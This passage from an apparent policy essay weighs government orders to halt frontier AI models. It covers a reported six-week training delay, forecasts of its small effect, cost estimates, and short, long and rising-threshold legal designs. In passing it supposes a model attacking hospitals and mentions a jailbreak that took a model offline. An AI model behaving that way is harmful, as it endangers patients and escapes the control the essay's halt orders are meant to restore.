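Anthropic provided a rough test of how much a halt to training achieves. On 30 November, it announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, though no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but said that developers needed to slow down.

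The next day, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the training can use whatever the researchers learn in the meantime.

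Lifland expects a larger effect from another of Anthropic's promises, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. If this practice continued throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), two of Lifland's colleagues estimate that a lasting 15% cap on the share of companies' computing power used for such research would cause a delay of about a year.

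These estimates suggest an order that stops one training run but lets research continue is a poor way to delay a capability the whole industry is approaching. If the order left 100,000 rented chips idle for six weeks, at a combined $6 million a day, it would cost about $250 million, or roughly $100 million for each day of delay. An order under the FRONTIER Act could suspend all development of a model and might achieve more, but rival companies would continue developing theirs.

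The estimate is of little use for judging a halt that targets what a particular model is doing now. Stopping a model that is attacking hospitals prevents the next attack, even if another company will have an equally capable model a few days later. The estimate also leaves out what a developer can repair during a delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, it reduces p, and that may matter more than the two or three days. The figures also come from a model of AI progress whose results Lifland himself calls highly uncertain.

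Officials should ask what will be different when a halt ends. If the developer will have closed a security gap, a halt of a few weeks may be worthwhile. If the halt would only delay the same model, the order needs a better justification than the general danger of capable AI.

### Short orders, long orders and a rising threshold

One position is to let officials act on little evidence, but only for a short time. The closest legal model is the Senate's rejected 72-hour plan for factories. The campaign group ControlAI says in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that "every second counts" in an AI emergency, and proposes a practice shutdown of all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months. Drills would make real halts faster and show which hospitals and banks need a backup, so they could raise e and lower C.

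The main danger of short orders is that officials will issue one after another. A law can forbid repeat orders unless the facts have changed, as the FRONTIER Act does for its provisional orders. Short orders also don't last long enough for a fault that takes two months to repair, unless somebody can extend them.

The opposite position is to require strong evidence and then let the order last. The AI Kill Switch Act leans this way, since officials must wait for an incident but their order never expires. Amodei wants the government to be able to block releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk, after "a well-defined administrative process". Requiring strong evidence would reduce false alarms and let investors and customers plan around the rules. But a process that takes weeks is too slow to stop an attack that takes hours, and an order with no end date can stay in force after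 the evidence no longer supports it.

It might also be impossible to end such an order fairly. Westover argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. A model might therefore stay offline permanently if its developer had to prove it safe, but officials might never be able to halt anything if they had to prove danger beyond serious dispute. Lifland accepts that officials will have to make contested judgements, and still prefers that to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits.

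Under the third position, the threshold starts low and rises as the halt continues. A senior official could stop a model for 72 hours on reasonable suspicion. A judge could extend the halt to two weeks on probable cause, and after that the government would have to show that its account was more likely true than not. The FRONTIER Act also requires more evidence for a final order than for a provisional one, but a judge becomes involved much later.

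There are good reasons for the threshold to rise as a halt continues. The daily cost tends to grow, because customers who would wait three days for a model will not wait three months. The first days usually prevent the most harm, since defenders can use them to block accounts and repair systems. Officials also have time to run more tests, and if they search hard for two weeks and find nothing more, that is evidence that the model is safe.

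The law should require stronger proof of the risk as a halt continues, without requiring the risk itself to be higher. Suppose careful tests establish that a model has a 5% chance of starting an epidemic. It should stay offline on the ninetieth day as well as the first, even though an epidemic is unlikely. The government should have to prove the 5% figure more firmly as time passes, but if it had to show that an epidemic was more likely than not, it would have to let the model return.

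A rising evidence threshold would have affected the past cases differently. EPA could have taken its study of pregnant rats to a judge within three days, because it had held the study for two years. Frank Young could have ordered grapes off the shelves overnight, but on the third day, two days before he lifted the ban, he would have had to defend relying on a single unconfirmed test. The government would have had to explain Amazon's jailbreak to a judge on 15 June, the day Anthropic's engineers met officials in Washington to find out what would get Fable back online.
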